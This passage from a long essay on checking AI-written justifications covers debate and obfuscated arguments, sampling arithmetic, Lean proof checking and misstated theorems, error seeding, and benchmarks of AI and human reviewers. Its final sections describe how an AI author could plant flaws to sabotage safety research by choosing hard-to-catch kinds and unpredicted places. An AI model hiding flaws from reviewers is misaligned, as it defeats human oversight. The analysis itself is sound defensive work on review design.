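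Obfuscated arguments may be hard to build in most subjects. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that whoever builds one has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere. The reply was that weak versions are common. For example, someone who has to find the best option may offer the best one they have found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can usually expose this by finding the better option. Factoring is unusual because there is almost no partial progress between having no factor and having one.

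The experimental evidence is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown that people can write such arguments in general. They had written several, "eyeballed them" and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, the answer was "Not systematically". So nobody knows how many of those flaws a physicist new to the trees would have found.

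*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still names obfuscation as the main way debate could fail to give the answer that a full examination would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debates in some settings probably tend to end in obfuscation, but the evidence they cite is the same set of physics debates.

Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem when Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tried debate on a different subject. Their debaters, most of them from a university debating team, argued about short stories that the judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story. Of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong, only about one was hard to follow.

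But the subject and the rules were both different. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges could ask questions, and debaters could quote the story word for word, so an honest debater could often settle a point by showing the passage. Barnes and Christiano were deliberately looking for the limits of debate on tricky questions. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on questions that are harder or draw on much more knowledge, and that a more skilled dishonest debater might find a strategy that theirs missed.

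## What checking some or all of the steps can show

A reviewer who doesn't know where a flaw might be can still closely examine randomly chosen steps. How well this works depends mostly on how many of the steps are flawed.

Suppose an argument has n steps, m of them flawed, and the reviewer checks k. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) ways to choose k steps out of n, and a random choice makes them all equally likely. The reviewer misses every flaw only if all k steps come from the n − m good ones, which can happen in C(n − m, k) ways. So

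chance of missing every flaw = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

If an argument of n steps has a single flaw, a random sample of k steps has a 1 − k/n chance of missing it. In an argument of 1,000 steps, checking 100 gives only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance requires checking 950. If a reviewer initially thinks the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none, 100 checks that find nothing lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

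Suppose the reviewer checks 300 of the 1,000 steps and finds nothing wrong. If nine steps were flawed, a sample of 300 would include none of them 4.0% of the time, and if eight were flawed, 5.7% of the time. At the usual 95% level, the reviewer can rule out nine flawed steps but not eight, and a conjunctive argument fails if even one step fails. If the argument had a million steps, the same 300 clean checks would be consistent with nearly 10,000 flawed ones.

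### Checkers who miss errors

The formula holds only if a reviewer who checks a flawed step always notices the flaw. If the reviewer notices it with probability d, the chance of finding a single flaw falls from k/n to dk/n, and checking every step raises it only to d.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested how well AI judges assess expert-graded proofs of competition problems. The six models' average accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, with correct and incorrect proofs weighted equally. The researchers then had an AI agent search for prompts that would make one open model find the actual mistake in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, the model found 108 of the mistakes, or 77%. That figure is for whole proofs, so applying it to single steps is only illustrative. At that rate, 100 checks would find a lone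 flaw among 1,000 steps 7.7% of the time, and 300 clean checks could not rule out eleven flawed steps, compared with eight if checks caught every flaw.

If the misses were independent, three readings that each catch 77% of flaws would have about a 1% chance of all missing a given flaw. Twelve of the prompts together caught nearly all of the 140 errors, but the agent had refined them on those same proofs until they did. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B, identified only 90 errors with the same twelve prompts.

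Strict checking can go wrong too, by rejecting correct work. Prompts tuned to find errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The problem is worse for long arguments. A checker who wrongly objects to one good step in 100 will almost never pass a sound argument of 1,000 steps without comment, and will raise about ten objections that somebody then has to judge.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways the judges let errors through. Sometimes a judge repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it. At other times it invented a justification missing from the proof and passed the proof as if the author had supplied it. Human experts may make this second mistake too, since reading a technical text involves filling small gaps. One of the prompts made use of this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

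### Faults that lie between the steps

Some arguments are unsound although a checker who takes the steps one at a time would pass every one of them.

Checking the written steps, even all of them, can miss a premise that nobody wrote down. The counterfactual-rebuttal paper that one of Anthropic's agents wrote never stated that the model's first answers were right, although its proposed fix for sycophancy depended on this. A reviewer might notice the gap when checking the inference that needs the premise, but only by asking what else would have to be true, and a helpful reader may fill in the premise without noticing.

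A term may also change meaning between steps. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, give an example from a proof of an olympiad problem. One lemma establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier claim but violates the later one. The earlier lemma is correct, and the later one follows from the fact as cited, so a checker has to compare the two to see the problem. In a justification, "honest" might mean "gives the same answer whatever the user believes" in the description of the experiments and "tells the truth" in the conclusion. A reviewer who draws 100 of 1,000 steps at random has about a 1% chance of drawing both of the steps that would need comparing.

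Finally, judging each step correctly may not be enough to establish the conclusion. If a reviewer rightly judges each of 1,000 independent steps to be 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five training stages lowers a model's honesty score by three points, and the author correctly reports each drop as within the noise, the model may have lost 15 points by the end.

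Checking steps in isolation can also make a reviewer too strict. In Naik and colleagues' study, a prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading led models to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that the models overlooked the proofs' overall structure, which can resolve apparent local inconsistencies.

Barkallah and colleagues try to keep the benefits of small checks while showing the checker how the steps depend on each other. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion, its proof and a list of the other modules it uses. A checker then sees one module at a time, together with the premises and conclusions of the modules it relies on, and must confirm that those premises hold before accepting the use of those modules. This is how the checker caught the shift in the olympiad proof. On 200 AI-written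 competition proofs, the modular checker and a model that read each proof whole both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular checker raised fewer false objections. On 100 research papers whose authors had later acknowledged 109 errors, it also found more of the errors than the whole-text reader.

This method needs no formal language, so in principle people could apply it to a justification written in ordinary prose. However, the model's rewrite may not be faithful to the original. Barkallah and colleagues have the model compare the two versions and fix any differences, but this check also relies on a language model's judgement. Their tests cover only mathematics, where premises are much easier to list than for a claim about why a model flatters its users.

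### When a small sample is enough

Sampling works well for conclusions that survive a few errors. Among 1,000 steps, the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw falls quickly as the number of flaws rises:

| Flawed steps | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 100 | 29 |

Suppose a justification needs only the claim that more than 90% of the training examples are labeled correctly. If that claim is false, at least a tenth of the labels are wrong, and 29 random checks will probably find at least one of them. 29 checks would also be enough for a million examples, because the chance of finding a wrong label depends on the proportion that are wrong rather than the size of the dataset.

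The reviewer must draw the sample after the author has handed over the data, and must have a way to recognise a wrong label. If the same faulty grading program produced the labels and checks them, the sample will appear to have no errors. A claim about label quality is usually only one part of a justification. The inference from a small model to the successor may fail even if the labels are as good as the author claims.

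### Spreading an error through a proof

An author can sometimes rewrite a proof so that a single error shows up almost everywhere, and checking a small sample can then expose it. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, proved in 1992 by Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others, showed that every formal proof can be rewritten this way. The reviewer reads a fixed number of bits from the rewritten proof, however long it is. A correctly rewritten valid proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, whatever the author writes will fail at least half the time. Twenty independent repetitions bring the chance of being fooled below one in a million.

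A simplified version shows how one error can spread:

1. The author writes the proof as a string of bits, and the rules for a valid proof become equations about those bits. Suppose there are 1,000 equations, each fixing whether the number of ones in some set of bits is odd or even. The proof is valid if all 1,000 hold.
2. The author then writes out a table with one entry for every possible set of bits: 1 if that set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. For the string 101, the table has eight entries. Changing the last bit changes the four entries for sets that include it. Any two different strings give tables that differ in exactly half their entries.
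3. The reviewer tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 equations and adds up those that come up heads. Adding odd-or-even equations gives another equation of the same kind, about a single set of bits, so one entry in the table settles it. If only one of the 1,000 equations is false, the coins include it half the time, and then the total is false too. With several false equations, the total is false whenever the coins pick an odd number of them, which also happens half the time.
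4. The author might have filled the table with convenient entries that match no string at all. To test for this, the reviewer picks two random sets and adds their entries. The result should equal the entry for the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. A table that almost always passes this test agrees almost everywhere with a genuine one. The reviewer can avoid the few bad entries that remain by working out each value from two other entries chosen at random.

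If the table is genuine, checking ten of these random totals exposes a single false equation 99.9% of the time. Checking ten of the original equations at random would expose it 1% of the time.

The equations for real proofs also involve products of bits, which require a second table. A table for n bits has 2^n entries, too many to write down for any proof of interest. The full theorem uses shorter encodings, whose length grows only polynomially with that of the original proof.

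The theorem requires a statement in a formal language and a complete formal proof for the author to encode. The reviewer must still read the whole statement. An obfuscated argument of the kind Barnes and Christiano built by repeated splitting would not qualify, because the author has no proof of its one false leaf. The claim "The model agrees because it seeks the user's approval" doesn't qualify either, because no equations hold exactly when it is true. The encoded proof is also unreadable, so it would convince the reviewer that the statement is provable without showing why.

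### Checking every step by machine

A computer can usually check every step of a complete formal proof quickly, so there is no need to check only a sample. In Lean, a language for definitions, theorems and proofs, a comparatively small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one program checks all of Mathlib, a mathematics library of 2.5 million lines written in Lean, in about 100 seconds.

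Such a check guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, given the definitions. It also rules out faults between steps. An inference fails if a premise it needs is missing. Each term keeps a single definition, and the proof must end with exactly the statement the author set out to prove.

Length is much less of an obstacle to checking a proof than it was. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the Lean version has about 43.1 million lines.

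The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 someone published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that passed Lean's kernel but was invalid. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), it exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that had also passed it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post from the same week, argues that independent checkers add little, and its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel. The postmortem gives some evidence that they are useful. A search with a specialised AI model found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

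Lean now comes with four additional kernels. For one of them, Claude wrote a proof, under close human supervision, that the kernel cannot accept a contradiction. That proof depends on the official kernel, which checks it, and on set theory being consistent. A deceptive author would now need to find compatible bugs in several programs, which is hard, though de Moura notes that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. The reviewer has more reason to worry about what the theorem means than about bugs in the kernels.

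### The doubt moves to the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily someone could misstate it. A two-line version about Lean's natural numbers looks right but is false, because those numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake does little harm because it makes the claim too strong, so no proof of it will pass.

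A mistake that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous, because the checker then accepts the proof. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equality with a subtraction, and in Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The altered statement in effect requires only that p + q − N be zero, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even N from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. An ordinary calculation then showed that 3 and 3 do not add up to N for 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers tested.

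An experienced reader can spot either mistake in a few lines, but some statements are much longer once they include every definition they depend on. Xena reports that a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, without any proof, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The proof is about 7,700 times as long, so machine checking removes almost all of the reading. But Xena also says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of certain exceptional groups carefully, and it treats the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning is sensible for a classification, since leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and unprovable, but as the Goldbach example shows, the existence of a proof does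 not rule out a statement that is too weak.

The formal theorem may also be different from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, carries a notice that Lean's kernel has accepted the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

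One safeguard is for the reviewer to write the statement. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a tool called Comparator that takes the statement from one file, the proof from another, and a list of permitted axioms. The author then can't weaken the statement or add a convenient axiom. But writing the statement takes skill. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people with at least basic Lean knowledge to formalize problems and their proofs. Access to AI tools raised the chance of getting both right by 30 percentage points, plus or minus 20. One problem went unsolved even with AI. The tools predate the spread of coding agents, so people would presumably do better today. The participant who relied most heavily on AI had little experience in Lean or mathematics and solved only one problem.

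A machine-checked theorem doesn't confirm the written explanation that comes with it either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version and found that the two don't correspond. An AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds if the result passes the kernel, so it can replace a faulty step with one that works. The formal theorem then stands, but the reasons given in the text remain unchecked. This would matter to someone reviewing a training method, who needs the reasons as well as the result. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result concerns the worst case, so it gives little indication of how often translation fails in practice.

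### The Yang–Mills review

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows what it takes to review a formal statement on a difficult subject. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts. The material ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*). There was also a version in Lean.

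In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". On 3 November these experts were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. They did not try to verify the proof line by line.

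The experts found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Checking the proof's steps would not have revealed this, because the proof was valid. The experts wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that they had checked the first submission and that it did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction relies.

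In this case the review worked within about a month, but the experts had several advantages. Their field had standard definitions to compare with, and they knew the subject well enough to see that the theorem was insufficient and to say what a sufficient one would require. They also had only one result to examine. A reviewer of a successor's training method would be looking for the same kind of weakness in a statement about honesty or safety, and neither has a standard definition.

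### What could be stated formally about a training method

Convergence is the clearest candidate for formal checking. The theorem about Adam has an exact statement, and the proof checker Lean would have rejected its proof at the step that treats possibly negative differences as if they couldn't be negative. But even a correct proof would have covered only convex losses, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex. The reviewer would have to notice that the theorem assumes convexity and know why that matters.

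People can also state exact claims about the objective. In the sycophancy example, they can easily prove that the consistency training loss is smallest when the model gives the recorded answer with certainty, whether or not that answer is true.

Some guarantees cover an entire training procedure. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

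P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, including one person's record can't raise the probability of any outcome by more than about 10.5%. Researchers can prove this for suitable procedures because the definition refers only to the procedure and its data. Even then, a theorem about exact real numbers may not cover the program that runs. Numerical precision mattered for most of Gupta and colleagues' models, so the formal statement would also have to describe the program's arithmetic.

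"The successor will be honest" can't yet be stated in Lean. A natural definition of honesty is that the model never asserts what it believes to be false. Writing that in Lean would require a function that takes the model's weights and an input and returns what the model believes, and another that identifies what its answer asserts. Nobody has either function. The AI could offer a substitute, such as the claim that the model's output matches a listed answer on each of 10,000 questions. That claim is exact, but the reviewer could check it by running the model, without any proof, and would be back to judging the successor by a test. A more ambitious substitute might take thousands of lines of definitions, all written by the AI under review.

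Part of the argument could still go through a proof checker such as Lean. The AI would list its unproved claims as named assumptions and prove only that the conclusion follows from them. "Honest" could remain an undefined symbol, since Lean checks the logic whatever the word means. The AI would have to state every premise the proof needs, and Lean can list the assumptions the finished proof uses. The reviewer might have eight assumptions to examine instead of 1,000 steps, and would examine all of them.

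The assumptions would be the hardest parts of the justification, though, and one of them may contain most of the conclusion. The proof for the sycophancy cure in the previous section would assume that nothing relevant changes between the largest model tested and the successor. Lean would accept that assumption like any other, but if it is false, the proof gives no reason to think the successor will be honest.

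## Flaws planted to test reviewers and flaws planted by the author

A reviewer's approval is worth more if the reviewer would probably have noticed a false assumption or a bad step. One way to measure this is to plant known flaws in otherwise sound justifications, give them to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are, and count how many flaws they catch. Software engineers have used this test, called error seeding, since the 1970s.

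### Estimating how many flaws remain

Error seeding also gives an estimate of how many genuine flaws the reviewers missed. Suppose someone plants 20 flaws in a long justification. The reviewers find 12 of them, along with 9 flaws that nobody planted. If they catch genuine flaws at the same rate as planted ones, which is 60%, then

genuine flaws = genuine flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found = 9 × 20 / 12 = 15,

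and 6 genuine flaws remain. *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997), an article for programmers, uses the same formula on a program in which testers have found 31 of 50 planted bugs and 600 real ones. It estimates about 967 real bugs in all.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted flaws, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the number of genuine flaws left could be between 2 and 16.

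When reviewers find no genuine flaws, the formula gives zero whatever their detection rate, so it doesn't help. This is the usual situation when someone is about to accept a justification. Planted flaws are still useful because they measure the detection rate, which determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a justification is equally likely to contain one flaw or none. If reviewers who catch 60% of planted flaws find no genuine flaw, the chance that there is one falls from 50% to 29%. If they catch 95%, it falls to 5%.

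All of this assumes that planted and genuine flaws are equally hard to find. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea of seeding to H. D. Mills and compares it to counting wildlife by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. It concedes that equal difficulty "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". If some bugs are easy to find and others are hard, the estimate in effect covers only the easy ones. Suppose a program has 10 easy bugs, which testers find 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which they find 10% of the time. They will find about 10 of the 20. If 20 bugs are planted and all are easy, testers will find about 18 of those, and the formula will give a total of about 11, which implies that one bug remains when there are really ten.

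*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a direct test of the assumption. The experimenters took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. Both planted and genuine errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which is encouraging. But errors of the same type differed widely in difficulty, so planting the same types of errors as the genuine ones is not enough to make them equally hard to find. Occasionally a planted error corrected a genuine one.

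The flaws planted to test reviewers are also limited to ones that someone at the reviewers' level could think of, because whoever plants a flaw has to understand it. A stronger AI knows more than its reviewers, so the flaws that matter most in its justification may be of kinds that nobody on the reviewers' side could have invented.

The same arithmetic works without planted flaws if two reviewers work independently. Suppose the first finds 10 flaws, the second finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 80% of the flaws on the first reviewer's list, so the 12 are probably about 80% of all the flaws, which again gives a total of 15. This estimate uses only genuine flaws, but it is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

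### Sound and flawed versions of the same experiment

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in proposals for machine-learning experiments and tested whether AI models could distinguish the flawed version from the original. This task is close to judging the evidence in a justification, since both require deciding whether an experiment would support its intended claim.

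They built each test item from a paper that a leading conference had selected for special presentation:

1. A language model extracted the facts of one experiment, marking anything the paper left out as unspecified, and wrote them up as a proposal.
2. It planned a single methodological flaw, then edited the proposal to introduce it. The typical edit changed 2% of a text of about 1,050 words.
3. Other model calls checked that the original was faithful to the paper, that the edit changed the actual experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper, and that nothing in the wording gave it away.
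4. The researchers removed pairs that a group of models found easy. This left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

The most common flaw, in 20.5% of the pairs, was a confounded comparison, where something else changes along with the factor under study. In some edits, the measurement no longer matched the claim, or one method had an unfair advantage such as more tuning. In 7.8% of pairs, the experiment relied on a theorem whose conditions no longer held, as when someone applies a convergence theorem for convex losses to a neural network. In 2.8%, information leaked from the test data. Other edits produced degenerate comparisons or circular evaluations.

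One type of flaw, the "blocked mechanism", bears directly on mechanism claims. The edit removes the situation in which the mechanism would make a difference. For instance, someone might test a fix for sycophancy on questions where the model never gives in to users even without the fix. The experiment would run without trouble but couldn't show whether the fix works.

Each model saw both versions and chose the sounder one, then chose again with the order reversed. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer in at least one order on 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. When each presentation is counted separately, the two models were right about 86% to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

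Many models changed their answers when the order of the two designs changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in exactly one order on 871 of the pairs, or 47%. Ebadian and colleagues looked at 8,781 such cases across 19 models. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning behind the correct answer identified the planted flaw and why it mattered, so most were not lucky guesses. When the flawed design came first, the same model often missed the flaw or defended it. In one case, a model called a design's exclusion of failures from its win rate a red flag, then praised the same exclusion after the order changed. The researchers have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first affects how a model judges the original.

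Asking twice, with the order swapped, and discarding inconsistent answers would help with this. When Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in both orders, it was right about four times in five. But a reviewer with a single justification can't use this method, because there is no second version to swap it with.

### Why flawed designs can look better

When models chose the flawed version, they had often identified the relevant problem but given it too little weight. One preferred a design in which captions leaked some of the answer, because the design disclosed the leak and the alternative didn't specify its procedure. Another chose a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. Models also repeated the flawed proposal's reasons for a choice as if those reasons were evidence that the choice was right.

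These habits probably work most of the time, because careful researchers tend to write specific descriptions and common methods have usually survived some criticism. But specific descriptions and common methods are indirect signs of quality, and an author can easily add them to an unsound proposal. Stating exactly how much data leaks into a test makes the description more precise but doesn't fix the leak. Following convention doesn't ensure that an experiment supports a particular claim either, because the standard metric for a field may measure something else.

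Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw raised their accuracy on 896 harder pairs, and naming the type of flaw raised it further, by a larger amount. Giving them separate written critiques of both designs also helped, even without any hint that someone had altered one. Reviewers of a real justification don't know whether it has a flaw, let alone what type. They could tell a model to assume there is one, but every pair in this test contained a flaw, so the result doesn't show how many sound designs a model told this would reject. The proof checkers that Naik and colleagues tuned to find errors also rejected many correct proofs.

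### Judging one proposal alone

A reviewer of a training method usually has one proposal to judge, so Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design separately from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher score. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse than when it saw the two designs together. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Attempts to improve the prompt, including a scoring guide written for each item, did not close the gap.

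Suppose the scores of sound and flawed designs follow two bell curves of equal width. At 68.8%, a pass mark that accepts 90% of the sound designs would also accept about 72% of the flawed ones. If 1 proposal in 20 were sound, about 6% of the accepted proposals would be sound, barely more than the 5% before review. The 68.8% figure is for small, hard-to-see flaws, and a model would presumably reject crude ones much more often.

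Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. People with graduate-level training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, mostly ones that strong models had failed. After seeing the planted flaw, they confirmed it was real and serious in 166. After adjusting for the excess of difficult pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. When the validators disagreed with the label, they mostly considered the edited design a legitimate alternative. So even a perfect judge might not score 100%, and Opus 5's 77.9% is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

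The benchmark measures AI reviewers and gives no comparable figure for unaided people. The validators picked the original in 59% of pairs before learning which it was. But they saw the differences highlighted, knew that one version was flawed and could answer "unclear", and their pairs were unusually hard. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the 59% as a measure of human performance.

### Finding a flaw in a whole paper

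In Tampered ML, a reviewer can compare the two versions to see where they differ, but a reviewer of a whole paper must also find the faulty passage. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to create 713 cases in which an accepted machine-learning paper contains an inserted error that undermines a central claim. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, included the faulty passage among its ten guesses 39.1% of the time and among its top three 19.2% of the time.

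PaperAudit-Bench, another benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, comes with its own AI detector. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested that detector and 11 other systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers. The detector and one other small model each caught under 3% of the errors. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 81.1% of the errors in machine-learning papers but only 61.3% of those in astrophysics papers. Instructions made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee report, and 37.3% when given a prompt of nearly a thousand lines.

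These percentages depend heavily on who planted the errors and how. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models quickly found the first set, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. The best system caught 71 of the new set, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system raised the possibility that some were unreported. The counterfactual-rebuttal mini-paper has the same kind of gap, because it doesn't state its assumption that the model's first answers were right.

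### Planted errors and human reviewers

Medical journals have tested human reviewers this way. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent an emergency-medicine journal's reviewers an invented drug trial with ten major errors. The 203 who responded found about a third of these errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent reports commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

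*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, and each paper contained nine planted major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect, and a Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concluded that it may improve error detection slightly.

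These figures may understate what reviewers noticed. Someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to write up a third, since one is enough to reject a paper. For the same reason, such low detection rates do less harm in journals than they might elsewhere. A reviewer can reject a paper with nine major errors after catching any one of them. But if a justification has a single flaw, a reviewer who catches 29% of major errors, as in the first *BMJ* paper, would miss it 71% of the time.

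Reviewers who approve a paper also tend to find fewer of its flaws than those who reject it. In Baxt and colleagues' trial, reviewers who recommended acceptance had found 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who recommended rejection. Schroter and colleagues similarly found that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

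A more recent study planted errors in an AI's judgement rather than in a paper. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores, each by at least two points on a five-point scale, but left eight of these out of the analysis because they were not valid tests. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts clearly disagreed with planted scores 44% of the time and with correct ones 10%. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

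The experts rarely changed their own ratings, doing so 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. They had already scored the videos alone, so keeping their own score was often the right response to a bad one from the AI, and a low rate of changes doesn't show that the planted errors misled them. Noticing an error therefore has to be measured separately from acting on it. A reviewer of a stronger AI's training method would lack the experts' main protection, which was an independent answer formed beforehand.

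All 12 experts missed one genuine error that the AI caught. A biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and one expert said they didn't know enough to judge. Dong and colleagues had excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge, so the 44% applies to errors a careful viewer could confirm from the video itself.

### When the author plants the flaw

So far, the reviewers' side has planted the flaws. An AI that wanted to sabotage safety research could also plant a flaw in its own justification, and it would choose a place where it expected the reviewers to miss it.

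Predictable checks are of little use when the author plants the flaw. Suppose reviewers have time to examine 100 of the 1,000 steps in an argument, and always choose the statistics. An author who knows this can put the flaw in a step they won't examine. If the reviewers instead draw 100 steps at random after the author submits the argument, a flawed step has a 10% chance of being in the sample, whether the flaw was planted or an honest mistake. The author can't lower that chance without predicting the draw or changing the argument once the draw is known.

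Checking steps at random keeps the author from knowing where reviewers will look, but the author can still choose the kind of flaw. Suppose a seeding test uses equal numbers of three kinds, and reviewers catch 90%, 80% and 10% of them. Their 60% average is a reasonable estimate for honest mistakes spread evenly across the three kinds. But an author who plants a flaw deliberately will use the third kind, which has a 10% catch rate. If reviewers check a random one in ten steps, their chance of finding the flaw is only 1%. If there is a kind of flaw that nobody thought to plant, the reviewers don't know their lowest catch rate.

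The reviewers can improve their odds by looking more often where they are worst at finding flaws. Suppose they can examine either the data or the theory but not both, and would catch a flaw in the data 90% of the time and one in the theory 30% of the time. If they choose by tossing a fair coin, an author who knows this will put the flaw in the theory, and they will catch it 15% of the time. If they examine the theory three times out of four, they will catch a flaw in either place 22.5% of the time, so knowing the policy doesn't help the author.

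All these calculations assume that the flaw is a step someone could recognise as wrong. An author who knows more than the reviewers might not need a false step. Stating a setting or a number without explaining it could be enough, because the text would then contain nothing untrue. In two well-known cases from cryptography, a better-informed designer gave outsiders unexplained numbers.

### The tables in DES

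In 1975 the US government published a proposed standard for encrypting data, later called DES. IBM had designed it with the involvement of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes. The core of DES is a set of eight tables, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM and the NSA did not publish the reasons for the entries, and many outsiders suspected that the tables hid a weakness only the NSA could exploit.

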